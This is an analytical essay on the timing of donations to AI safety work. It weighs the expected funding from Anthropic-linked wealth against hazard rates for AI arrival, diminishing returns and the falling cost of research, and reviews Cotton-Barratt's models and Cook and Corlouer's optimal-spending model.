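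Manifold's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way around that obstacle. An employee who wanted to give $100,000 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would trade shares for cash from an outside donor who wanted to own part of Anthropic. MATS would get the money at once, and the outside donor would hold the shares until a later sale. By April 2025 Anthropic had shown little interest. A swap like this increases early funding only if the outside donor had been planning to give later. If that donor would have given the cash away immediately, the swap only changes who gives now and who gives later.

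The best time to give also depends on how much a donor has. According to Carol N, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while she and her colleagues favoured 30–50%. A donor with $10 billion for AI safety has far more than the $310 million that others now spend. Their own gifts would lower the value of each further dollar, so they should spread them over many years even if later funding were certain. A donor with $200,000 gives too little to have this effect, and Forethought accepts that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

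### Money that may not arrive

Kaufman's $10 million is a forecast, and there are good reasons to doubt such forecasts. A contributor to Asterisk's discussion noted that the estimate of $40 billion a year depends on the valuations of two volatile companies. Spending that much would also be like creating five new Gates Foundations, which would take time even if the money were there. Nick Laing, replying to Kaufman, expected "moderate-heavy disappointment" because, in his view, few people under 40 who come into a fortune give away even millions of it.

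When later spending is uncertain, the expected value of a saved dollar is the average of its value in each outcome, weighted by probability. Suppose a dollar's value is inversely proportional to total spending, which is $1 million this year and will be $10 million next year with a probability of 0.7 and $1 million otherwise. A dollar next year is then worth 0.1 times as much as a dollar this year in the first case and the same amount in the second, so its expected value is 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of a dollar this year. Using the average spending of $7.3 million instead gives 1/7.3, or about 0.14. This is too low because it obscures the outcome in which the larger sum never comes, which accounts for about four-fifths of the saved dollar's expected value.

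Giving now is still better, since a marginal dollar is worth 1 this year and 0.37 next year, but the advantage is much smaller. Savings would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 in a year to justify waiting, compared with 10 if the $10 million were certain. The uncertainty also changes the best plan for a larger donor. The value of the next dollar falls as the donor gives more this year, reaching 0.37 at $1.7 million, and any further money should be divided between the two years. If the $10 million were certain, the donor would give $9 million this year before saving any. Small donors can therefore mostly ignore this uncertainty, but a foundation that pays for a large part of a field should keep some money in reserve, as the winter after FTX's collapse showed.

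Shares in AI companies are a poor hedge against the new money failing to arrive. Suppose the shares double if the money arrives, since the donors' wealth depends on a high share price, and halve if it doesn't. They gain 55% on average, but a dollar kept in them has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.29, compared with 0.37 for a dollar kept in cash. The shares do worse than cash because they lose value when money for safety is scarce and each dollar is most useful. Someone who holds money back in case the Anthropic fortune disappoints would do better to keep it in something that doesn't fall with Anthropic.

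Expected funding can also fail to arrive because donors never give it. One commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity* had expected far more donor interest after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, in which prominent researchers and executives warned of extinction from AI, but saw little. Another argued that established foundations could already spend ten times as much if they wanted to, and blamed excessive caution and a failure to expand grantmaking. If that is right, more wealth alone won't raise spending much, and the probability of 0.7 in the example may be too high. A third commenter offered to bet that donors with much more money would be interested in the field within two years.

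### Cheaper research later

A dollar may buy much more research in a few years, particularly if AI systems do the work, a possibility MacAskill and Davidson emphasise. If AI can replace human researchers, organisations will no longer have to find and train staff, which is a large part of why they expand slowly today.

If research became ten times cheaper next year, the $200,000 that Kaufman's donor saved would buy as much research as $2 million buys now, and the $10 million from other funders would buy as much as $100 million buys now. The donor's gift would increase the total by 2% and add 0.020 log units, as it would without the fall in price. Each saved dollar would buy ten times as much research, but each piece of research would be worth a tenth as much because there would be ten times as much of it. Under logarithmic returns, these two effects always cancel.

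They stop cancelling if returns diminish at a different rate. Let η (eta) measure how steeply the value of research falls, so that doubling the amount of research multiplies its marginal value by 2 to the power of −η. Logarithmic returns have an η of 1, which means that each doubling halves the marginal value. At an η of 0.5, a doubling lowers it by only 29%. If others spend *a* and a unit of research costs *p*, a marginal dollar achieves

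*a*^(−η) × *p*^(η − 1).

The price has no effect when η is 1. The table shows the value of a dollar next year relative to a dollar this year if others' spending grows tenfold.

| How steeply returns fall | Same price | Research 10 times cheaper | Research 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| η = 1 (logarithmic) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| η = 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

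If returns diminish slowly, a tenfold fall in the price of research just offsets tenfold growth in others' spending, and a hundredfold fall makes a later dollar worth three times as much as one spent now. If returns diminish steeply, cheaper research makes a later dollar worth even less, because the other funders will already have bought nearly all the research that matters.

The case for saving until AI can do the work depends on η as well as on price. Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of unknown difficulty supports a value near 1. η would be higher for testing every new model to a fixed standard, since testing a model again once it has met the standard gains little. MacAskill and Davidson's argument would be strongest if replacing human staff lowered η, so that a huge budget could pay for useful work on many subjects at once. But η would stay high if, as MacAskill worries, large-scale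 philanthropy depends on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

The cancellation also holds only in a flow model. In a stock model, a dollar that buys ten times as much next year does ten times as much good, provided AI has not arrived by then. This somewhat supports a view that *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes as occasionally heard, that people or machines will do most of the relevant safety work at "crunch time" and that most present work is marginal. The view is most plausible for research whose results last and that AI could do unaided. It is much weaker for work that must happen in a particular year, such as advising on a bill before a vote.

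### What Kaufman's readers disputed

Readers of Kaufman's post challenged the assumptions needed to turn his example into advice. One asked how close to logarithmic the returns to typical charities are. The ranking of the plans doesn't depend on returns being exactly logarithmic (η = 1). If savings earn nothing, giving everything now beats waiting by a factor of 3 when η is 0.5, 9 when it is 1 and 85 when it is 2. The two plans would be equal only if returns did not diminish at all.

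A greater risk is that the charity cannot use the money this year. Kaufman wrote that, in his experience running the early-warning project, scaling up takes time. If a small team receives an extra $200,000 in December and doesn't spend it until the following year, the gift does only as much good as one made that year, 0.020 log units instead of 0.182. Someone who wants to front-load should therefore ask each charity what it would do with the money in the next twelve months.

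Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that such uses exist. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity* cites promising projects that could not raise all the money they needed on Manifund, a fundraising website for such work. A commenter on the essay who makes small grants described a £10,000 grant that supported someone for six months and led to one of the most upvoted posts of its time on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A post's popularity is weak evidence that the research was useful, but such stories would be rare if all the cheap opportunities had already been funded.

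The same reader who asked about returns wondered whether Anthropic donors would spread their gifts over many years. Tax rules might give them a reason to. Tyler Kolota said he would give only as much each year as he could deduct, and he put the limit at 60% of income for cash and 30% for shares. If the extra $9 million in Kaufman's example arrived in equal parts over five years, others would spend $2.8 million next year instead of $10 million. Waiting would then add 0.069 log units, and giving now would still be better, but by 2.6 times instead of nine.

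Vasco Grilo asked whether tenfold growth was plausible. He estimated funding related to effective altruism at about $900 million a year. Ten times that would be $9 billion a year, or 3% of Kaufman's $300 billion valuation of Anthropic. Anthropic's value has since risen to about $1.5 trillion, which makes tenfold growth easier to imagine. The $9 billion is now 0.6% of the company's value and less than 4% of the $248 billion promised to charity, but donors would still have to choose these causes and pay out promptly.

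David Manheim raised the most important question for an individual donor, which is whether the new money will fund the work they want to support. He expected Anthropic's wealth to do little for groups that campaign to pause AI development, and more for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Another reader expected the new donors to concentrate on the United States. The growth factor *G* should therefore measure growth in funding for the work the donor wants to support. If a tenth of Kaufman's extra $9 million went to that work, its funding would grow from $1 million to $1.9 million, so *G* would be 1.9 instead of 10. If none of it did, *G* would be 1, and a donor who expected a return above their discount rate would do better to wait.

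American law makes some of these gaps predictable. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity, but the law limits how much it can lobby. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. Anschell notes that Anthropic matches its employees' donations only to 501(c)(3)s, and thinks the OpenAI Foundation is unlikely to fund 501(c)(4)s. The law also caps how much each person can give to a political candidate, and the cap is the same for billionaires as for other citizens. Money for lobbying and elections will probably grow more slowly than money for research, so a small donor who cares about both has more reason to fund research soon.

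But growth in the opponents' budgets can reduce the value of a later dollar, as growth in the supporters' budgets does. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity* estimated that AI safety advocates spent around $10 million a year to influence American policy, when figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend over $100 million against regulation. If influence depends on each side's share of total spending, a dollar from the much smaller side is worth roughly 1 divided by its opponents' spending. The condition for waiting is then the same, with *G* as the growth in the opponents' spending. Many of those opponents also own AI shares.

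## What an uncertain arrival date for advanced AI adds

Kaufman's flow-model argument for giving early depends on total spending in each year. In a stock model, where research accumulates until AI arrives, later spending is a reason to give early only if the arrival date is uncertain.

If everyone knew that advanced AI would arrive in exactly ten years, late entrants would lower the value of early and late dollars equally. A donor could buy 1.8 times as much research by first investing the money at 7% for nine years. With or without late entrants, the donor should therefore wait until researchers would have just enough time left to finish the work.

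Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in year three or year ten, and late entrants raise accumulated research from 1 unit to 10 in year five. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to accumulated research, so a dollar is worth 1 if AI arrives in year three and 0.1 if it arrives in year ten. A dollar spent in year one helps in both cases, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. A dollar spent in year six helps only if AI arrives in year ten, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The early dollar therefore does 11 times as much good as the later one, compared with twice as much if there were no late entrants.

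*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI developers. Since very capable AI could plausibly arrive before 2030, developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, which they could put in place even if such AI came that soon.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked whether safety researchers should work now to prepare for AI that arrives within 20 years or for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. The answer also affects when to act, because people who start in 2035 can prepare only for the later arrival.

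His direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. The value of extra work on early arrival, relative to extra work on late arrival, is then

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

The variable *p* is the probability that AI arrives in the period, and *n* is how relevant today's work will be. Researchers can usually see more clearly what a nearby problem requires, so *n*(S) tends to be larger than *n*(L). The variable *r* is the total research each problem will have received by the time AI arrives. Its ratio is *r*(L)/*r*(S) because an extra unit of work is worth less when it is added to a larger total.

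His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work today produces more work later. Suppose an extra grant raises all the work ever done on a problem by 1%. If the field grows exponentially from its own size, it will still be 1% larger whenever AI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, 1% more research adds the same benefit to a small field as to a large one, so the arrival date no longer affects the size of the benefit. An extra unit of work is still a larger percentage of a problem that has received little attention. The formula becomes

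*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S),

where *h* is the work done on each problem up to 2015. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied a few estimates of each ratio.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L), probability | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(S)/*n*(L), relevance of today's work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r*(L)/*r*(S), total research by arrival | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
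| *h*(L)/*h*(S), work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

In the direct-value model, the medians multiply to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on early arrival is about three times as valuable as work on late arrival. In the growth model, they multiply to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. He also thought the growth model's assumptions, particularly that growth feeds on itself and never levels off, were probably unrealistic and tilted the result towards late arrival.

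Three of the four medians come from only five guesses each, so changing a single guess could halve the figure for total research, from 10 to 5. The researchers held a discussion before estimating the probabilities, but not before estimating the other figures. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. The growth model's results range from 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt warned that using a different person's estimates might reverse the ranking.

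The result also depends on how steeply returns diminish. If η is 0.5 instead of 1, the tenfold difference in total research contributes a factor of only 3.2, and the direct-value model gives a ratio of 1.04, or almost no preference. If η is 2, the ratio is 33 in favour of early arrival.

Both models value every averted catastrophe equally. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that averting an AI takeover is worth more if society is then likely to handle its other problems well. Two people at Forethought separately guessed how valuable the future would be without a takeover. Their guesses were 29% and 54% higher if AI automates its own research by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, though they said they might rank the 2027 scenario higher if they repeated the exercise on another day. Applying corrections of that size to Cotton-Barratt's longer periods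 would lower his 3.3 to between 2.1 and 2.6.

The median probability ratio of 0.22 is out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several independent forecasting methods that now give earlier dates, and advises decision-makers to treat the shift as real evidence. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord put his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. If "soon" means before 2038 and "later" means after that, Ord's probability ratio is about 1. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-value model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both favour prioritising early arrival.

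The other medians have probably changed too. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided work on early arrival because that work would most likely look like 20 wasted years. Ord now thinks that professionals in the field are hedging strongly towards early arrival and may even be betting on it, while governments and academics do too little. If people have now done three times as much work on early arrival as on late arrival, *h*(L)/*h*(S) is one-third and the growth model favours late arrival again.

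### A rule for spending or saving

Cotton-Barratt's report compares two uses of today's work but doesn't cover when a donor should spend savings. The rule below is not in the report, but it follows from the same logarithmic assumption.

Let *p*(*t*) be the arrival density, the probability per year, as judged today, that AI arrives at time *t*. Let *R*(*t*) be the research accumulated by time *t*, and let *r*, without brackets, be the yearly return on savings. A dollar spent at time *t* is worth 1/*R*(*s*) if AI arrives at a later time *s*, and nothing if AI has already arrived. Its expected value is the integral of *p*(*s*)/*R*(*s*) over all arrival times *s* from *t* onward.

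A donor who waits a little earns interest at the rate *r* on that expected value. In exchange, they give up what the dollar would have achieved if AI had arrived while they waited, which is *p*(*t*)/*R*(*t*) per year. Spending now is better than waiting a little if

*p*(*t*)/*R*(*t*) > *r* × ∫ *p*(*s*)/*R*(*s*) d*s*,

where the integral runs from *t* onward.

When accumulated research doesn't grow, waiting is better only if savings return more than the hazard rate. For example, with a constant hazard rate of 10% a year and accumulated research fixed at 1, the left side is 0.1 today and the integral is 1, so savings must return more than 10% a year.

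If late entrants raise accumulated research to 10 after five years, a dollar spent today is worth 1 if AI arrives before then and a tenth if it arrives later. With a 10% annual chance of arrival, compounded continuously, the probabilities of these cases are 39% and 61%, so the dollar's expected value is 0.393 + 0.061, or 0.454. Waiting is better only if savings return more than the annual chance of arrival divided by this value, 0.1/0.454, or about 22% a year.

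The late entrants reduce the value of a dollar spent today by more than half, from 1 to 0.454, and the value of a dollar spent in five years by nine-tenths, from 0.607 to 0.061. About 87% of the remaining value of today's dollar comes from cases in which AI arrives before the late entrants do, though those cases have only a 39% probability.

*We need unhobbled donors* claims that existing AI safety donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late. The example supports this. If AI takes more than five years to arrive, a donor who gave at once has missed interest of 7% a year, which would have added about 0.04 to the value of each dollar. If AI arrives sooner, a donor who saved has lost each dollar's full value of 1. Weighted by probability, the loss from saving is more than 15 times the loss from giving too early.

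The required return depends on the hazard rate and how soon the new money arrives. The table uses the same tenfold jump in accumulated research.

| Hazard rate | No late entrants | Jump after 2 years | Jump after 5 years | Jump after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 27% | 17% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 38% | 22% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 23% |

Donors have the strongest reason to spend now when late entrants are about to arrive, because a dollar will soon have less effect. With a hazard rate of 10%, the required return is 22% when the late entrants are five years away and 54% when they are one year away.

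Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 4.5% a year. If the late entrants need five years, the required annual return is 16%. One reader of *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 14% and a required return of 25%. The two forecasts describe somewhat different events, but an ordinary stock-market return of 7% is below the required return for both.

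A tenfold jump is too abrupt, because accumulated research grows more slowly than yearly budgets. If a field has accumulated ten years of research at its present rate of spending and that rate rises tenfold, the total doubles after one year and takes nine years to grow tenfold. Using this gradual rise in the 10% example lowers the required return only from 22% to 19%. The required return also changes fairly little with how steeply returns diminish, from 17% for an η of 0.5 to 25% for an η of 2. The timing rule depends less on η than Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model does, because AI that arrives before the late entrants makes saved money worthless whatever η is.

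If accumulated research grows at a steady rate from today, the required return is the hazard rate plus that growth rate. A hazard rate of 10% and growth of 20% a year would require a return of 30%.

The rule compares spending now with waiting a little, so it can miss the benefits of waiting decades. In the example with the jump, savings that return 15% a year would overtake a dollar given today after about 30 years. This assumes nobody adds to the research after the late entrants' initial burst, which is hard to believe. The rule is also meant for a donor too small to affect *R*. A large funder has to choose a whole spending schedule, which is the problem addressed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*.

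### Danger that builds up over time

The rule treats AI's arrival as a single moment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead models danger that builds up over 18 months, while one company's AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the risk at every later moment, so a unit of knowledge is worth more the earlier the company acquires it.

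In Gan's baseline, the company should devote more computing power to safety, relative to what it gives customers, near the start of the period. Taking this extra safety compute from customers and concentrating it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though much of that reduction may come from the extra compute rather than its timing. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as a judgment, not an estimate.

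Early knowledge has a limited advantage in this scenario because three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the AI's progress. Knowledge gained at the halfway point therefore protects against three-quarters as much danger as knowledge gained at the start. Gan's baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never loses its value as models become more capable, but early research on today's systems may become less useful.

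### When the reason to hurry weakens

In 2014, Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early would be worth a tenth as much. If that loss builds up steadily over 30 years, it comes to about 8% a year. How much the loss matters for timing depends on why the early work is worth less.

Research may become outdated with age, but waiting gains little, because research done next year will age too, and with a constant hazard rate AI is on average no closer next year than it is now. If research loses 8% of its relevance a year, the required return in the five-year example falls from 22% to 20%. If it loses half its relevance every three and a half years, the required return is still about 18%. Without late entrants, ageing has no effect on the required return.

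The other possibility is that researchers learn over time which problems to work on, so a project started next year will be better than one started now, regardless of when AI arrives. Adding this improvement to the return on savings raises a donor's effective return from 7% to about 15%. That is enough to justify waiting if there are no late entrants, because the required return is then 10%, but late entrants raise the required return to 22%.

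A fall in the price of research also adds to the return on savings. In the example, with a financial return of 7%, saving would break even if the price fell about 15% a year, and AI systems that do research could lower it much faster. This is the strongest reason to save in a stock model. But other funders could buy the cheaper research too, so accumulated research would grow faster and the required return would rise. Forethought expects that if AI automates its own research by 2027, there will be little time to use human-level AI researchers before much more capable systems follow.

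Early work may also keep more of its value than these calculations assume. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a very incomplete line of research can help, because people could later direct AIs to continue it instead of relying more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. A reader who expects AI to come soon would add that work aimed at early arrival generally stays useful if AI comes later, more so than work aimed at late arrival does if AI comes early.

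In a stock model, a donor who is sure that AI will arrive after the late entrants has no reason to hurry. If the hazard rate is zero for the next five years, *p*(*t*) is zero, and waiting is better at any positive return. But even a small chance that AI arrives first can make waiting much less attractive. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year until the late entrants arrive and 10% afterwards. Waiting then requires a return of about 7%, compared with 1% if there were no late entrants. A donor with an ordinary stock-market fund would be roughly indifferent between giving now and waiting, despite a 95% chance that the late entrants arrive before AI.

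The late entrants might also start sooner if AI arrives sooner. If governments and companies always sharply increased their safety research in the last months before AI arrived, accumulated research would reach 10 whatever the date, and the required return would fall back to the hazard rate of 10%. Forethought thinks late arrival gives governments and philanthropists more time to notice the risk and raise their spending, which supports Cotton-Barratt's assumption that less research will have been done if AI arrives early. But spending that responds quickly to warning signs would reduce the difference in research between early and late arrival.

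Donors also have to find projects that can use the money in time. Forethought expects people to be scarcer than money if advanced AI comes soon. It suggests that funders focus on AI arriving around 2035, and that researchers who can start immediately focus on earlier dates. But it is considering how to spend tens of billions of dollars, a problem that matters much less to someone giving $200,000.

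Slow projects also pose a problem for small donors. Ord calculates that a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value, because there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first. If late entrants arrive after those five years, the book will also have to compete with everything they pay for. At Ord's hazard rate and with a tenfold jump in research, a dollar spent on the book achieves 0.08, compared with 0.28 for a dollar that produces equally good research at once. A slow project therefore has to be about three and a half times as good as a fast one to be a better use of early money, unless it also attracts later work. Ord similarly argues that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

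## How optimal-spending models for AI safety treat outside money

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled a large funder's spending schedule for the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022. They tentatively concluded that AI safety funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. But their model has only one funder, and nobody else in it adds to safety research.

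### How the model works

The funder controls all the money that donors have set aside for AI risk and buys two things with it. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, whether through personal connections or through laws. Let *M* be the money left, *R* the stock of research and *I* the stock of influence, and let *x* and *y* be yearly spending on research and on influence. With Cook's best guesses for most of the inputs, the yearly changes are

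change in *M* = *r*(*t*) × *M* − *x* − *y*

change in *R* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03 × *R*

change in *I* = *c*(*t*) × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25 × *I*.

Unspent money grows at the rate *r*(*t*), which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research that year and lowers the value of the marginal dollar by 38%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. The model combines features of flow and stock models, because returns diminish within each year but research carries over to the next, losing 3% annually. Influence fades much faster, halving in about 2.8 years, though having some makes it cheaper to get more. The factor *c*(*t*) is how much influence a given sum buys.

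Research and influence together determine a single measure of preparedness, *S*, in which each can partly replace the other. If AI arrives at a given moment, the probability that it goes well is

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀))).

This S-shaped curve is nearly flat when preparedness is low, steepest at *S*₀, where the probability of success is 50%, and nearly flat again close to certainty. The parameter *l* sets the steepness. The curve covers only the cases in which effort can make a difference. Leaving out the cases in which AI would go well or badly whatever anyone did doesn't change the best schedule.

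The funder then chooses the spending path that maximises

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*d* × *t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the arrival density and the discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. A computer searches for the best path, with no guarantee of finding it.

### The 2022 result

Cook and Corlouer varied the date of AI's arrival and the difficulty of making it safe. The table shows roughly what share of capital the funder should spend in an average year from 2022 to 2030.

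| Difficulty | Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

When the problem is harder, the best schedule is to spend faster if AI is likely to arrive soon, but slower if it is likely to arrive later, because the funder then does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises *U* by between 2% (hard, 2050) and 39% (medium, 2030).

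These percentages depend on conditions in 2022. Cook assumed donors had committed about $4 billion to AI risk, based on $32.3 billion of wealth connected to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried's fortune made up $17 billion of that wealth, and FTX went bankrupt 18 days after the model appeared. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he had spent only five minutes thinking about some of them. In late November he added a Monte Carlo simulation, still with a single funder, which draws the inputs at random many times to see which plan does best on average. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

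### Outsiders as rivals for influence

Outsiders affect the model mainly through *c*(*t*), as rivals for influence over AI developers. There may also be more developers to influence. Cook guessed that a given sum bought 90% as much influence in 2017 as in 2015, and 60% as much in 2022. He expected the figure to fall eventually to 2%.

Rising prices are a reason to buy early. If the price rises steadily and the hazard rate is constant, a small donor's savings have to earn the sum of the two rates to justify waiting. In Cook's guess, the price rose by about 8% a year from 2017 to 2022, so with a hazard rate of 10% savings would have to earn 18% a year. If influence became 30 times more expensive over the following ten years, they would have to earn about 44%. In the model, influence spending falls more sharply than research spending after 2030, probably because of this competition. Even with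 a median arrival date of 2050, it can be right in the model to spend heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive.

However, some late entrants will add to the funder's influence, such as a government that wants the same safety rules. In a second model, the funder builds up people, skills and trust, then uses them on urgent work. Cook and Corlouer suggest raising *c*(*t*) in this model to represent others working on the problem later. Each unit of effort then achieves more later, which is a reason to wait. Whether *c*(*t*) should rise or fall therefore depends on what the late entrants want.

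### Four ways to add outside money

Cook and Corlouer call the omission of outside research the model's "biggest weakness", especially for people who expect AI to take a long time, since outsiders would then do more research before it arrives. They suggest several remedies, each with problems.

The simplest way to include outside money is to let research grow by itself, turning the model's 3% yearly loss into a gain. This assumes that outsiders do research in proportion to what already exists. If the gain were 20% a year, a unit of research produced today would become 7.4 units in ten years, compared with 0.74 in the original model. The model would then attribute ten times as much research to a dollar spent today, including work that a government might have paid for anyway. Like Cotton-Barratt's growth model, it assumes that early work attracts later work. The paper notes that such growth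 would lead to an explosion of research and suggests a formula that slows it, but outside research would still depend on what the funder had already done.

Another option is to raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that someone else solves the problem and makes the funder's work redundant. Cook and Corlouer concede that this is unrealistic because the solution would come as a surprise. It also leaves out research that solves only part of the problem, and a constant discount rate can't represent a jump in spending at a particular date. In the earlier example with logarithmic returns, late entrants cut the value of a dollar by 90% if AI arrives after year five. To match that, the discount rate would have to be about 46% a year for five years, far above Cook's range of 0.5% to 5%, and then drop back to 2%.

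A more realistic remedy, which the paper proposes but does not implement, is to add a separate term for outside research to the equation for *R*, so that outsiders' work can follow its own path. Even then, the funder and the outsiders would each have their own diminishing returns, as if they never competed for the same researchers or projects. Suppose the funder spends $100 million in a year when outsiders spend $900 million. If they draw on the same opportunities, the value of the funder's marginal dollar should depend on total spending of $1 billion. With a separate term, it depends only on the funder's $100 million, which makes that dollar look five times as valuable as it is. The error is larger for smaller funders.

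The fourth proposal adds an inflow of new money, Φ(*t*), to the equation for *M*. New donors could arrive at random dates. Their money goes into the single funder's account, so the funder decides when to spend it and on what. This assumption might fit Anthropic employees who give through an established foundation, but it doesn't fit a government.

The authors tried a predictable inflow in preliminary experiments and doubted that it would change their advice much, but they published no figures. A simple example suggests that an inflow can make a large difference. Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend over two years, savings earn nothing, and research from each year counts equally. With no new money, the best plan is to spend $50 million each year. If another $50 million will arrive in the second year, the funder should spend $75 million in the first. If $100 million or more will arrive,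 the funder should spend all of its original $100 million in the first year.

The inflow may have made little difference partly because the 20% growth rate already included new donors. Cook based the rate on the growth of the movement's wealth from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, and about three-quarters of that increase was Bankman-Fried's fortune. Because the model applies the rate to unspent money, a dollar saved in 2022 grows to a little over $2 in five years. At 8.5% a year it would grow to about $1.50. Much of the difference is other people's money, which would have arrived whether or not the funder saved. Lowering the growth rate also lowered the best spending rate, so in this model, expecting a richer future is a reason to spend a larger share of today's money now.

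They also mention a more radical change, treating the funder's research as speeding up work that others would eventually do. A grant that produces a result three years early would then matter only if AI arrived during those three years. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of that is about 27%.

### Does one's own schedule stop mattering?

Cook and Corlouer justify the omission with a rough argument that the model can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that the funder's own schedule does not matter if there is a lot. On their S-shaped curve, this is true only when the amount of outside research is very small or very large.

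The value of a little more preparedness is proportional to the slope of the curve, *Q* × (1 − *Q*), which is 0.018 at a success probability of 1.8% and 0.25 at 50%. Outside research that raises the probability of success from 1.8% to 50% therefore makes the funder's own work about 14 times as valuable. Further outside research makes it less valuable again. The last column of the table shows the yearly return that savings would need to justify waiting, assuming that the outside research arrives all at once after five years, the hazard rate is 10%, and the donor is too small to move the curve.

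| Chance of success once outside research arrives | Value of one's own work compared with its value at 1.8% | Return needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9% | 5.9 times | 2.5% |
| 50% | 14 times | 1.1% |
| 88.1% | 5.9 times | 2.5% |
| 98.2% | The same | 10% |
| 99.8% | 0.14 times | 21% |

Under logarithmic returns, a tenfold increase in accumulated research raised the return that savings must earn to justify waiting from 10% to 22%. Here, late entrants who bring the chance of success to 50% lower it to 1.1%. If AI arrives before they do, the donor's work barely helps, and if AI arrives afterwards, work paid for from savings helps as much as work done earlier. Waiting therefore makes sense if the donor can invest in an ordinary stock-market fund, which can be expected to return more than 1.1%. Late entrants are a reason to hurry only if they bring enough research to make success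 almost certain.

The initial chance of success determines how much outside research it takes to make the funder's own work less valuable. In the hard case, where that chance is 4%, the funder's work stays more valuable than it was at the outset until outside research raises the chance above 96%. The threshold is 90% in the medium case and 75% in the easy case.

It is much less certain that the true curve is S-shaped. A logistic curve fits if the amount of preparedness needed lies within a fairly narrow range, so that work far below that range achieves almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt's assumption that the difficulty is uncertain by orders of magnitude seems more plausible for AI safety as a whole. An S-shaped curve may fit particular projects, such as a set of safeguards that fails if any part is missing.

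Results from Cook and Corlouer also suggest that the S shape matters less than the formula implies. Raising the funder's starting capital from $0.4 billion to $2 billion increases *U* by 0.127, or about 0.08 for each extra billion. Each extra billion adds about 0.035 between $4 billion and $6 billion, and about 0.008 between $6 billion and $40 billion. With these inputs, extra money is worth less at every step, probably because spending has diminishing returns each year and the arrival date is uncertain. This test covers only money that the funder controls from the start, so it doesn't settle what outside research would do.

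### Other models since and before

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, December 2022) uses the same model to estimate the value of better forecasts. It compares median AI arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later date and became nearly certain of the earlier one would gain up to 40% in *U* by changing its schedule. The schedules assume a single funder, but Cook adds that someone who becomes convinced that AI will come soon has an extra reason to spend, because the rest of the community is spending too little.

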